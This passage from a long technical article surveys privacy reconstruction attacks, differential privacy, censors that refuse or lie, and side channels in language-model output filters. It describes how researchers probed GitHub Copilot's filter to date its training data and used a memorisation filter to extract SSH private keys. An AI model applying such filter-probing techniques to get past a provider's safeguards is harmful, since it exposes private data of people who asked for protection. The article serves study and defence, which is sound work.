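For 100 people, $2^{100}$ is more than a million trillion trillion questions, which is too many for anyone to ask. The fast version instead uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding numbers that satisfy many inequalities at once. The attacker lets each person's value be anything from 0 to 1, finds values that fit all the answers, and rounds them. If a guess is wrong about $w$ people, many of its mistakes cancel out in a random group, but the group's total will still typically be off by about $\sqrt{w}$. If $\sqrt{w}$ is much larger than $E$, then with enough random groups, at least one answer will rule out the guess. The attack therefore works well only if $E$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For 10,000 patients, $\sqrt n$ is 100, so the errors have to be well under 1% of the number of patients.

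A case with four patients, A, B, C and D, is small enough to solve by hand. Only A and B have a diagnosis. The attacker knows that the system may change each count by up to 1, and starts with 16 possibilities for who has the diagnosis.

| Group | True count | Reported count | What the attacker concludes | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | at least two have it | 8 |
| A, C, D | 1 | 0 | at most one has it | 2 |
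| B, C, D | 1 | 0 | at most one has it | 1 |

After the second question, the patients with the diagnosis must be either A and B, or B and C. The third question rules out the second pair, leaving A and B. Although all three reported counts were wrong, the attacker now knows which of the four patients have the diagnosis.

The attacker was lucky here, because each error pushed the count to an extreme. If the system had reported the true counts, an attacker who still had to allow for errors of 1 would have been left with 11 possibilities. The theorem guarantees nothing with four people and errors of 1, because $4E$ covers everyone, but in a larger database the attacker doesn't need luck.

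The answers don't all have to be accurate. According to Cohen and colleagues, the fast method can be adapted to work when only 75% of the answers are close to correct, and a slow method needs only 51%. So an auditor that gave false answers to a fifth of queries would not be safe. The secret value can also be whether someone is in the dataset, which turns reconstruction into membership inference. If the clinic published fairly accurate counts of removals for enough different groups of patients, an outsider could work out the 40 names without asking about any individual.

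Errors larger than $\sqrt n$ stop the fast attack but don't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that computes every answer from the same random half of the records and scales the result up. Its answers could reveal everything about that half, even though no attacker can reconstruct the half it ignores.

### Diffix and the loans

Diffix, a commercial product from the startup Aircloak, let analysts ask unlimited questions about a private database and added a little random noise to each count. Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could break it. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) describes a successful attack that used Dinur and Nissim's approach on real records of 827 loans from a Czech bank.

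Cohen and Nissim's main difficulty was asking about random groups. Diffix added more noise for every condition in a query, so listing the members of a group one by one would have made the answer too noisy to use. They instead selected clients by doing arithmetic on the clients' identification numbers. One query, for example, doubled each number, raised it to the power 0.7 and counted the client only if the third decimal digit was below 5. This single condition selects about half the clients, in a way unrelated to their loans.

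They asked 3,500 such queries about each of four ranges of client numbers, which contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, below the square roots of these group sizes, which run from about 8.5 to 12. The linear program correctly recovered the targeted loan status for all 455 loans. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, about 1,150 queries were enough for 95% accuracy and 2,050 for 99%.

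Diffix already defended against repeated queries by adding some of the same noise to the answers whenever queries selected the same records, so an attacker couldn't remove that noise by asking again and averaging. The shared noise acts like the common cause in the clinic example, except that here it protects the data. It doesn't help when each query selects a different group.

Aircloak responded by forbidding arithmetic on columns that identify individuals. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) reports that Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around this restriction that year in a database of taxi rides by using the last digits of each pickup's latitude. They recovered passengers' payment methods with over 95% accuracy. They also reconstructed about 90% of the social security numbers in the data by asking for sums of single digits. Aircloak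 then restricted the query language again.

Cohen and Nissim ran these attacks in a test environment, starting with a complete list of client numbers. They also simulated an attack without the list, in which 12 of 100 possible numbers were in use. The same method found 11 of the 12, with no false positives.

### The 2010 US census

The largest demonstration used tables that anyone can download. For the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau swapped some households between areas, then published more than 150 billion counts, many of them for single census blocks. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) rebuilt individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

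In the easiest case, a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident. One table listed the resident as white, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. The full record appeared only when the tables were combined. For larger blocks, the researchers used a program that searched for records matching every published count. Only one set of records fit the counts for a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama.

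An attacker can tell when the reconstruction has worked. The researchers had the program look for two sets of records that both fitted the tables but differed as much as possible. If the largest possible difference is zero, only one set of records fits, and it must exactly match the file after swapping, with most adult ages in bands. This happened in 70% of inhabited blocks, which held 97 million people. Leaving out two sets of race tables would have lowered that figure by 14 million, to 83 million.

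Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so the Bureau had no reason to trust the one it found. The test for a single solution answers this objection for the 97 million. Abowd and colleagues calculated that at most 20.1% of records nationwide could differ from the true file. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), Muralidhar's own analysis gives results similar to the Bureau's once some of the mathematics is corrected.

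Paul Francis's objection is harder to dismiss. The Bureau's attack attached names to the reconstructed records and then inferred each person's race and ethnicity. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) instead guessed that everyone belonged to the largest racial and ethnic group in their block. His guesses were right 75% of the time, the same rate as the Bureau's inferences, and covered more people. They worked just as well on a version of the data that the Bureau had protected with noise.

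Abowd and colleagues' figures support Francis on the national average. When the attacker had accurate names, addresses, ages and sexes, the reconstruction was right 77.9% of the time and the simple guess 76.6%. But the guess is wrong about everyone who differs from the majority in their block. The researchers picked out 3.4 million such people who lived in exactly reconstructed blocks and were the only person there of their sex and age band. The attack was right about them 95% of the time.

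At the clinic, someone who guesses that no patient asked for removal is right about 99.6% of them but finds none of the 40, which is why the average misleads. Francis is right that the overall success rate was poor evidence of a privacy failure, but the result for the 3.4 million is much better evidence because it depends on their own census answers being in the tables. The harm is less clear, since an attacker must already know a lot about people and learns only their race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues point out that other tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or a child's adoption, but they didn't attempt this.

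### A limit on the likelihood ratio

Differential privacy, which the Bureau adopted for the 2020 census, sets a limit on how much any output can reveal about one person. Bun, Steinke and Ullman (2016), in *Make Up Your Mind*, give the standard definition. Let $M$ be a procedure that uses randomness to turn a dataset into an output. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's record, and for any set $R$ of outputs,

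$$\Pr[M(x)\in R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in R].$$

A looser version adds a tiny constant, $\delta$, to the right-hand side. Without $\delta$, the likelihood ratio always lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$, because $x$ and $x'$ are interchangeable. By Bayes' rule, no output can then change anyone's odds about that record by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever they knew beforehand. In their slides, Bun and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of a suitable $\varepsilon$, which allows a factor of about 1.105. The clinic's refusals have a likelihood ratio of 95, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.6 for each question.

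For counts, the usual way to meet the definition is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each step away from zero. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the true number of removals in some group is 12 with the neighbour and 11 without, and the system reports 15. The errors would be 3 and 4, so the report is $e^{0.1}$ times as likely with the neighbour as without. The typical error is about $1/\varepsilon$, or 10, which hardly matters for a count in the thousands but makes a count of 12 nearly useless.

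Under the composition rule, the limits add up. If each of $k$ answers is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, together they are $k\varepsilon$-differentially private, even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ per question, ten questions can multiply the odds by at most $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, and a hundred by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. For the neighbour, ten questions could raise the chance from 0.4% to at most 1.1%, while a hundred could in principle raise it to 99%.

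The second figure is a worst case, in which every answer points the same way as strongly as the rule allows. Independent noise partly cancels, so under the looser definition the noise in each answer has to grow only with the square root of the number of questions. A system built to answer 100 times as many questions needs about ten times as much noise in each answer. For $n$ questions about $n$ people, the noise needed is about $\sqrt n$, ignoring smaller factors, which is also roughly where Dinur and Nissim's fast attack stops working.

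### From denials to noise

Query auditing had slow checks, its denials could be leaky or needless, and it had no way to add up partial leaks comparable to that of differential privacy. A differentially private system only needs to keep a running total of $\varepsilon$. It doesn't need to know what an attacker has learned elsewhere or which colleagues are sharing their answers, as long as the total covers all of their queries.

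Adding noise also allows far more questions than the $n-1$ independent sums that an exact auditor can answer. Ullman (2013) reports in *Privacy and the Complexity of Simple Queries* that adding independent noise to each answer allows useful answers to nearly $n^2$ counting queries. Methods that carefully correlate the noise across answers can handle exponentially many queries, but they can take impractically long to run.

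A database with a fixed budget must eventually stop answering, but that refusal is harmless because anyone who has counted the questions can predict it.

The Census Bureau may now have to go back to withholding data. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that a Trump administration order in June 2026 banned the Bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy. That August, Bureau officials conceded that the rule would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

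Adding noise works for a census because people use census data to study populations. But the clinic's staff ask about one patient at a time, and noise large enough to hide a patient's record would also make the answer about that patient useless.

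## Refusing, lying and rewriting

Without adding noise, a developer can hide a fact about one patient by refusing the question, giving a false answer or rewriting the text around the fact.

Suppose the clinic changes its policy so that the assistant will discuss the neighbour's care but not the diagnosis. The employee knows the diagnosis is one of ten conditions and suggests them one at a time. The assistant corrects mistakes, so it replies that the neighbour doesn't have asthma, and then that the neighbour doesn't have diabetes. When the employee suggests epilepsy, the assistant says it can't comment.

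The assistant declines only when the guess is right, so declining confirms it. An employee who tries the conditions in random order needs 5.4 questions on average to identify the right one. Changing how the assistant replies to a right guess wouldn't solve the problem, because its corrections of wrong guesses also reveal information. Nine corrections rule out every condition but the right one, even if the employee never asks about it, and three raise the chance of each remaining condition from 10% to 14%.

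The assistant discloses nothing only if it gives the same ten replies whichever condition the neighbour has. It can decline all ten times, because the employee could have predicted every refusal, as with simulatable denials. It could also say no all ten times, but one answer would be false, and the employee would realise this by the tenth because they know the neighbour has one of the ten conditions.

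A language model could easily develop selective correction, although this is an inference from how the methods work. Developers usually train refusals on questions paired with their true answers, so a question that contains a wrong diagnosis may not trigger the refusal. An output filter that looks for the true detail has a similar weakness. If it blocked only a public figure's real birthday while the model still rejected wrong ones, anyone could find the birthday by trying all 366 dates.

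### Refusing the harmless answers too

Database researchers study this problem as controlled query evaluation. A program called the censor keeps a list of secrets and a log of what the user already knows. Before each answer, the censor checks whether the answer and the log together would logically imply a secret, and distorts the answer if they would. In *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Weibert trace the approach to Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet (1983), who studied refusal, and to Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995), whose *Foundations of secure deductive databases* allowed the database to lie. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes a version with richer rules about what to protect.

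The censor protects a secret $\Psi$ if, for every database and every series of questions, some other database where $\Psi$ isn't true would give the same answers. The user can't tell which database is real, so they can't be certain that $\Psi$ is true.

Biskup, in *History-Dependent Inference Control of Queries by Dynamic Policy Adaption*, gives the rule for a censor that only refuses, in a database where every question has a yes or no answer. Unless the user already knows the answer to question $\Phi$, the censor refuses if either possible answer would expose a secret:

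$$L\cup\{\Phi\}\models\Psi\quad\text{or}\quad L\cup\{\neg\Phi\}\models\Psi$$

Here $L$ is the log, $\neg\Phi$ means that $\Phi$ is false, and $\models$ means "logically implies". The second condition serves the same purpose as a simulatable auditor's unnecessary refusals. Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* gives the example of job applicants, some of whom have cancer. The censor must also refuse questions about the healthy applicants, even though their health is not secret.

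A secret can also be a combination of facts. Suppose the clinic wants to hide that a patient both has hepatitis and works in a kitchen. Biskup's censor answers whichever question comes first, the one about hepatitis or the one about the kitchen, and refuses the other. As with query auditing, this works only if a single log covers all users.

Real databases also have gaps. In *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005), the censor refuses to answer if the secret is true or the database has no information about it, and otherwise truthfully says no. Suppose the records of 1,000 applicants show cancer for 10, no cancer for 900 and nothing for the other 90. The censor refuses 100 questions, and a refusal raises the chance that the records show cancer from 1% to 10%. This satisfies the definition, because a gap in the records could also explain the refusal, but an employer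 could still use the refusals to screen applicants. The definition rules out certainty but, unlike differential privacy, doesn't limit the likelihood ratio.

### When lies run out

A censor that lies only has to check the true answer, because a user who gets a false one doesn't see that anything is missing. That seems to make its job easier, but it also has to keep its lies consistent with all its earlier answers.

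Suppose a patient called Mia has hepatitis but not HIV, and both diagnoses are on the list of secrets.

| Question | Truth | Censor protects each diagnosis separately | Censor also protects "hepatitis or HIV" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Mia have hepatitis or HIV? | yes | yes | no |
| Does she have hepatitis? | yes | "yes" exposes it, "no" implies HIV | no |
| Does she have HIV? | no | after a "no" above, "yes" states a secret and "no" contradicts the first answer | no |

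The first censor tells the truth at the start, because "hepatitis or HIV" doesn't reveal which one Mia has. At the second question it is stuck. If it lies, the user concludes that Mia has HIV, which is both on the list of secrets and false. Researchers call this a "hopeless situation". To avoid it, a lying censor has to protect the disjunction of all the secrets, meaning the statement that at least one of them is true. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*, have the censor lie whenever

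$$L\cup\{\text{true answer}\}\models\Psi_1\lor\Psi_2\lor\dots\lor\Psi_m .$$

The clinic may have to deny a lot. If the secrets are the names of patients who asked for removal, it has to deny that anyone ever asked. With the ten conditions, the method fails before the employee asks a question, because the employee already knows that one of them is true.

Answering "I don't know" doesn't always help either. Studer and Werner (2014), in *Censors for Boolean Description Logic*, describe a database in which $a$ is true, $b$ is false and there is no information about $c$. The secrets are that $a$ is true and that $b$ is false. A user asks whether $c$ implies $a$ and whether $b$ implies $c$. The censor can safely say yes to both. Then the user asks about $c$:

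- "Yes" would prove that $a$ is true.
- "No" would prove that $b$ is false.
- "I don't know" would prove both. A database of simple facts with nothing on $c$ can confirm the first implication only if $a$ is true, and the second only if $b$ is false.

Biskup and Weibert combine lying and refusal in one censor, which lies where it safely can and refuses only when every possible answer would expose a secret. In that case it refuses whatever the truth is, so the refusal reveals nothing. The combined censor doesn't have to protect disjunctions, and it can give more true answers than a censor that only lies or only refuses.

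Studer and Werner also compared the methods in a richer logic, where "I don't know" reveals almost nothing. They wanted a censor that distorts an answer only when the truth would expose a secret, and that leaves every secret deniable even to a user who knows the algorithm. They proved that a lying censor can meet both requirements and that a truthful one can't. In *No-Go Theorems for Data Privacy* (2020), Studer proved impossibility results of this kind without assuming a particular logic.

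Much like a truthful censor for a logical database, refusal-based unlearning aims to distort as few answers as possible and say nothing false. A language model isn't a logical database, but if the parallel holds, better training can't make its refusals deniable. In the theory of such censors, "I don't know" counts as a lie if the system has the answer, so a model trained to give that reply is already using the lying method.

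### Hiding that there is a secret

In the examples so far, the user knows which facts the censor protects but not which of them are true. Biskup and Bonatti's *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* also considers users who don't know which facts are protected. For such users, Biskup's *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (2000) found that refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers.

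The comparison covers only how well each method protects the facts on the clinic's confidential list. A refusal can still reveal that something is on the list, which matters more for target leakage than the number of useful answers.

An example from Biskup and Weibert is closer to the clinic's problem. Jim sneaks off to a football match when he is supposed to be doing housework, and his wife later asks whether his team won. If she finds out that he knows, she will know he went. Answering "yes", "no" or "I'd rather not say" would show that he knows, so he has to claim that he doesn't. To keep the secret without lying, he would have to refuse to discuss any match, including those he missed.

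### Changing as little as possible

Rewriting makes the text vaguer to avoid both refusing and lying outright. *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2007) shows how this can fail in tables of medical records. In its example, Andre and Kim were born in November 1930, and five other patients were born in December. The publisher removes the names and wants at most half of the records for each birth month to show HIV.

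Andre and Kim both have HIV, so the November group breaks the rule. The publisher's algorithm merges the two months into "Nov/Dec 1930". This gives a single group of seven people, two of whom have HIV. The table now seems to meet the standard, and a reader who knew only the seven names would put each person's chance of having HIV at two in seven, or 29%.

A reader who also has a public list of birth dates, such as a voter register, and knows that the algorithm never merges groups unnecessarily can work out who has HIV. If both HIV records belonged to people born in December, they would be two out of five, which the rule allows. The rule also allows one in each month. There are 21 ways to assign two HIV records to seven people, and only one of them requires a merge. Since the groups were merged, the reader concludes that Andre and Kim have HIV.

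The attack still works if the algorithm merges only some of the December records, or if the public list includes people who aren't in the table. It can also work when every disease counts as sensitive. Wong and colleagues' experiments on real data suggested the attack was a practical concern.

Their remedy first groups records without looking at the diagnoses, so a merge no longer shows that a diagnosis required it. It then takes further steps to protect the sensitive values. The full method lost about as much information as a leading algorithm for the first step alone, and took only slightly more computing time. A simulatable auditor applies the same principle by deciding, without looking at the data, whether to refuse.

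### Leaks from rewritten text

Wong and colleagues worked with tables, so applying their argument to a language model is an inference. This extension requires assuming only that the system leaves harmless text alone and that readers know this.

A generic replacement can reveal the term it hides if the model uses it only for that term. Wong and colleagues point out that "lung cancer" can become either "cancer" or "respiratory disease", and that the second may not be sensitive at all. Suppose a clinic's assistant writes "respiratory disease" for its 10 patients with lung cancer but "asthma" for 90 others. Anyone who has read a few summaries will realise that "respiratory disease" means lung cancer. If the assistant wrote "respiratory disease" for all 100, a reader could infer only a 10% chance that a given patient had lung cancer, but the summaries of the other 90 patients would be less useful.

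A black bar or the word "removed" shows more conspicuously where something was taken out, and the rest of the sentence often narrows down what it was. A reader can easily guess the missing word in "She takes insulin for her [removed]". If the bar is as long as the original word, its length also helps the reader tell "HIV" from "schizophrenia".

A plausible false answer has no such mark, but it can still be evidence of removal if the assistant gives it more often for removed patients than for others. Suppose 1% of the other patients have hay fever, and the clinic trains the assistant to say that all 40 removed patients have it too. The assistant then reports hay fever for about 140 people, 40 of whom are on the removal list. Hearing "hay fever" raises the employee's estimate that the neighbour is on the list from 0.4% to 29%.

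The clinic could instead invent diagnoses in the same proportions as the real ones. The employee could then learn nothing about the list from a diagnosis alone. But a neighbour with an invented asthma diagnosis might still have a real prescription for insulin, so the assistant would have to invent a matching prescription too, and perhaps a referral. The employee could also reword the question or ask a colleague to try, and a model that handles each conversation separately might invent a new disease each time. A lying censor avoids this by using its log to keep its answers consistent.

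Some unlearning methods already produce substitute answers that nobody chose. NPO, for example, gave a wrong author's name, which would not by itself have revealed a removal because a retrained model gave the same name. But NPO also produced a garbled line about debris that anyone would have found odd.

Withdrawing an answer midway may be the worst of these designs, since the user sees the start of the answer and where it stopped. ChatGPT's error on "David Mayer" revealed the blocked name in this way. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to say, in alphabetical order, which of the ten conditions the neighbour has. If a filter cuts it off after "diabetes: no", the employee can identify the hidden condition by looking at the next name on the list.

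Wong and colleagues compare their attack to timing attacks on encryption, in which the time a computer takes to respond reveals something about a secret key. In 2003 Boneh and Brumley used one to recover a web server's private key within hours. One defence is to make every operation take as long as the slowest. An assistant could do the equivalent by holding back the whole answer until the filter has checked it, then sending either the answer or a standard message after a fixed delay. Users would wait longer, and the standard message would still be a refusal.

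### Who pays for a false answer

Biskup and Weibert argue for refusal in hospitals because doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication. After a refusal, a doctor can look for the chart or phone a colleague, but a plausible false diagnosis gives them no reason to do either. Doctors are also less likely to catch the lies that best protect a patient's privacy.

Invented answers also make the true ones less trustworthy. If the clinic's staff know that the assistant invents diagnoses for 40 of its 10,000 patients, but not which 40, they can't be sure of any diagnosis without checking it elsewhere.

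The problem gets worse when users can change the records. The method from Biskup and colleagues sometimes reports that a change succeeded when the database didn't make it. Suppose the clinic never gives a certain drug to patients with hepatitis, and a receptionist who mustn't know that Mia has hepatitis tries to add the drug to Mia's record. Rejecting the change would reveal the diagnosis, so the system reports success but leaves the record unchanged. The receptionist then believes that Mia is on a drug that nobody has prescribed.

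False answers can also harm people who never use the system. The lie about hepatitis made Mia appear to have HIV, and an invented name might belong to a real person. Studer and Werner warn that supposed knowledge about someone can lead to that person losing a job, paying higher insurance fees or being wrongly accused. Language models can produce such claims even when nobody intends it, as ChatGPT did with its false bribery story about Brian Hood. A developer that trained a model to make false statements about someone who had asked to be forgotten would be deliberately creating the kind of error that people can ask OpenAI to correct.

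These harms depend on the subject. If a model has to forget the plot of a novel, an invented plot will mostly annoy readers, although it may also misrepresent the author. For medical, legal or financial facts about real people, a visible refusal is usually less harmful than an invented answer, even though it can reveal that somebody asked for the facts to be removed.

Falsely answering "I don't know" is milder than inventing a diagnosis, because it misrepresents only what the system knows. It can still be dangerous if a nurse asks about drug allergies and takes the answer to mean that none are on record. After exact unlearning the answer would be true, but the nurse would still need to check for allergies elsewhere.

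## Filters that block memorised text

Some developers filter a model's answers only to stop it from copying its training data word for word. Language models memorise some of that data, including news articles, lyrics and code, and sometimes reproduce long passages of it. The simplest filter compares each finished answer with the training data and discards any that match. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that this leaves the user with no answer whenever the model is too confident in a memorised passage. The filter also misses answers that begin as a copy but later differ from the original.

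Memorisation-free decoding checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of some fixed length, such as 20 tokens, that occurs in the training data, the filter substitutes the most likely token that wouldn't. To make the lookup fast, it stores the training sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags an unlisted one.

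The clinic could put the 40 removed histories into such a filter. Suppose the neighbour is called Rosa Lind, the filter checks sequences of six words, and the history includes "Rosa Lind takes tablets for epilepsy". The model writes the first five words and is about to add "epilepsy", but the filter finds the full sequence on its list and substitutes the model's second choice, "migraine". The resulting sentence reads well but is false. However, an employee who tries to get the assistant to write the sentence with each of the ten possible conditions will find that it can write all of them except epilepsy, the actual diagnosis.

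### What the filter can't output

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that any filter of this kind leaks information about its list. If the system outputs a sequence of the length that the filter checks even once, that sequence is certainly not on the list, because the filter would have blocked it.

A sequence that doesn't appear is weaker evidence, since the model may have given it a low probability. If users can switch the filter off, the attacker can compare the model's output with and without it. If they can't, the attacker can write a context in which the sequence is by far the most likely continuation. A capable model will then almost always produce the sequence unless the filter blocks it.

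Debenedetti and colleagues call this a privacy side channel. They define it as any case where an attacker can probe the parts of a system around a model to learn significantly more about its training data or users' queries than a similar attacker could learn from the model alone. Those parts include programs that clean the training data, prepare the input, check the output or reject suspicious queries. Such an attack needs only queries and their responses, whereas a timing attack on encryption needs physical measurements.

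### Dating Copilot's training data

The researchers tested GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that suggests code. Its users could turn on a filter that blocked suggestions matching existing code. The researchers took tqdm, a popular open-source library, and randomly picked dated changes whose code was still in the latest version. They then tested whether Copilot could produce each piece of code with the filter on.

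The share of changes that seemed to be missing from the filter's list jumped in October 2021. Copilot could produce the code from every later change. The results for earlier changes included several mistakes, probably because the filter matched code only approximately, but the estimated date didn't depend on any single result. The researchers concluded that GitHub last collected Copilot's training data in October 2021, the same cutoff as other OpenAI models of the time.

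The experiment dates the filter's list, which may differ from the model's training data. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes a filter that blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters if they matched public code. OpenAI's other models have a matching date, so the list and the training data plausibly coincided. The same test would probably fail today. GitHub (2023) announced an updated filter that checks suggestions against an index of all the public code on its site, which it now refreshes every few months. An attacker would learn when GitHub last updated the index rather than when it trained the model.

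### Keys the model never saw

In their other experiment on output filters, Debenedetti and colleagues recovered whole secrets. They used GPT-Neo, a family of freely available language models, and built a memorisation filter for it from every 20-token sequence in its training data. They then added 1,000 OpenSSH private keys to the filter. These keys are secret files that let their holders log in to other computers, and the models had never trained on them.

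| Model size (parameters) | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| 1.3 billion | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| 2.7 billion | 89.8% | 344,000 |

Model size made almost no difference to the success rate, even though the largest model is more than 20 times the size of the smallest. This is expected if the leak comes from the filter.

The attack is feasible because an attacker can use the filter to check a guess one token at a time. Each key had about 512 characters from an alphabet of 64, so guessing a whole key at once could take up to $64^{512}$ attempts. If the attacker confirms each piece before guessing the next, the attempts for each piece add up instead of multiplying. The attack took about 660 queries per character.

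The test for a single token was right more than 99.9% of the time, but there were over 10,000 possible next tokens. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would make about ten wrong tokens appear to be on the list, alongside the right one. The researchers therefore tried common tokens first and followed each candidate further, because a wrong one eventually leads to a point where no next token seems to be listed.

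To repeat this on a real service, an attacker has to know some of the text already, and the provider might notice hundreds of thousands of similar queries. But few secrets are as hard to guess as a private key. Rosa Lind's diagnosis, for example, is one of ten conditions, so the employee needs at most ten attempts.

This also makes a filter a risky backup for exact unlearning. If the clinic retrains its model without the 40 histories but keeps them in the filter as a precaution, the model would contain nothing about those patients, but the system could still reveal their histories. OpenAI's blocklist raises a similar concern, because people have to verify their personal details to get on it, and the model may never have learned some of those details. Whether anyone could extract them depends on how the blocklist matches text.

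### Why private training doesn't help

A developer can train a model with differential privacy by limiting how much each record can change the weights and then adding noise. This protects the weights, but the filter works from the original records, which have no noise in them.

Suppose the system would output some sequence 90% of the time if a certain record weren't in the data. If the record is there, the filter brings that down to zero. Differential privacy would require

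$$0.9\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\times 0,$$

which no finite $\varepsilon$ can satisfy. Debenedetti and colleagues express this by saying that the filter has unbounded sensitivity, where sensitivity means the largest change that one record can make to the output.

They also measured the effect of a less obvious filter, the removal of near-duplicates from training data. Developers often do this, partly because models are more likely to memorise repeated text or images. The researchers added 256 near-copies of one image to a dataset, so that the original's presence affected which copies survived the filter. They then trained models with differential privacy on what was left. The standard analysis correctly gave an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for the training step alone, but the true figure for the whole system, including the filter, was at least 7.5. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 would let an observer's odds that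 the original was present change by a factor of about 2.7, while 7.5 would let them change by a factor of about 1,800.

### Other people's questions

A filter can also leak what other users have asked. Attackers sometimes fool an image classifier by submitting slightly altered copies of a picture until the classifier gets one wrong. One defence stores a fingerprint of every image any user submits and rejects new images that are too similar to an earlier one.

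Anyone can then find out whether somebody else has submitted a particular image by submitting it too. Debenedetti and colleagues sent 1,000 images to such a system as if they were ordinary users, then told them apart from 1,000 others without error. A separate log for each user would stop the leak, but an attacker could then avoid detection by spreading the altered copies over many accounts.

A database's query auditor also has to pool everyone's queries, so its refusals can similarly reveal those queries to anyone who hasn't seen the whole log.

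Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the image filter could wait for a random number of similar queries before it rejects one, but they didn't test this. The random wait would probably help only in part. If the number were equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, and one other user had submitted the image, the attacker's first attempt would be rejected only a tenth of the time. But a rejection would still prove that somebody had submitted the image.

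### What current filters report

Commercial language model services now often report why they stopped generating text. The API's reply can include a reason code alongside the text or in place of it. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* and Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* list several codes that relate to memorised or private text.

| Provider | Code or field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
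| Google | RECITATION | The text may repeat an existing source |
| Google | BLOCKLIST | The text contains a term from a configured blocklist |
| Google | SPII | The text may contain sensitive personal information |
| Microsoft | Protected material text | Whether the service detected a match with known text, and whether it filtered it |
| Microsoft | Protected material code | The same for code, plus an example of a matching repository and its licence |

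A reason code removes the attacker's main uncertainty, which is whether the filter blocked a sequence or the model was just unlikely to generate it. If the clinic put its 40 names on a blocklist, the reason code would reveal as much as a refusal. The code for personal information seems to describe a kind of text, so it would reveal less about who had asked for removal.

The codes go to the software that called the model, and that software's developer decides what users see. In *finishReason*, a post on a Google developer forum, Daniel describes a legal assistant whose users saw only a generic error. The underlying message was that the text "may contain material that resembles existing copyrighted works". The users had uploaded the documents themselves, including contracts, leases and court reports. False alarms like these make a code weaker evidence that the text was on any list. But in *Encountering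 the finishReason*, another developer reports that some halted responses came with a link to the matching source on the web, which would let an observer check the match.

GitHub has moved from hiding matches towards showing them. Users can still block matching suggestions, but if they allow them, Copilot gives the addresses of the matching files and any licence it finds. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), its autonomous coding agent doesn't support blocking and highlights the matches in its logs. GitHub says matches make up less than 1% of suggestions.

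Microsoft discloses much of what its filter covers. It says its index of code stops at 6 April 2023, so nobody needs an experiment to find the cutoff. For text, it names webmd.com as a protected site, and the filter flags more than 11 words of a song's lyrics or more than 200 characters of a news article. Users learn little from a match they could have predicted from these published rules.

### Rewriting the matching passage

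Memorisation-free decoding can leave visible damage, because it changes one token and then lets the model continue. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence about a storm in which the filter had left an extra space and dropped the end of a word. Most of the copied text remained. A reader who noticed the odd spacing would have a clue that a filter had changed the text.

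Once an answer is complete, BloomScrub finds the copied passages and has a language model rewrite them. It then checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. If a copied passage is still too long after a set number of attempts, the system can refuse to answer. In tests on news articles, about 20% of unfiltered answers contained a copied passage of more than 100 characters, and rewriting removed nearly all of these. With a stricter limit of 50 characters, 10.9% of answers about New York Times articles still contained a copied passage over the limit after rewriting, but none did when the system was allowed to refuse.

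Zhang and colleagues measured copying and text quality, but not what a rewrite reveals. Fluent rewriting should be harder to notice than a misplaced space. But because the system guarantees that no long copied passage gets through, an attacker knows that any long passage that appears word for word isn't on the list. The attacker can also infer that a passage the system keeps rewording is probably on it.

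BloomScrub is also designed to preserve facts, since copyright generally doesn't protect them. It would be little use to the clinic because a reworded sentence could still reveal that Rosa Lind has epilepsy. Without refusals, it also sometimes leaves long names intact.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes two methods that combine a pair of models instead of consulting a list. CP-Fuse uses two models trained on different parts of the copyrighted text and favours words to which both assign high probability, which should suppress passages that only one has memorised. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words, such as "the", from a smaller model. Without a list, an attacker can't look up which passages are blocked, although memorised passages might still be unusually rare in the output. CP-Fuse requires the developer to divide the copyrighted text cleanly between the two models.

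### Adding noise to a filter

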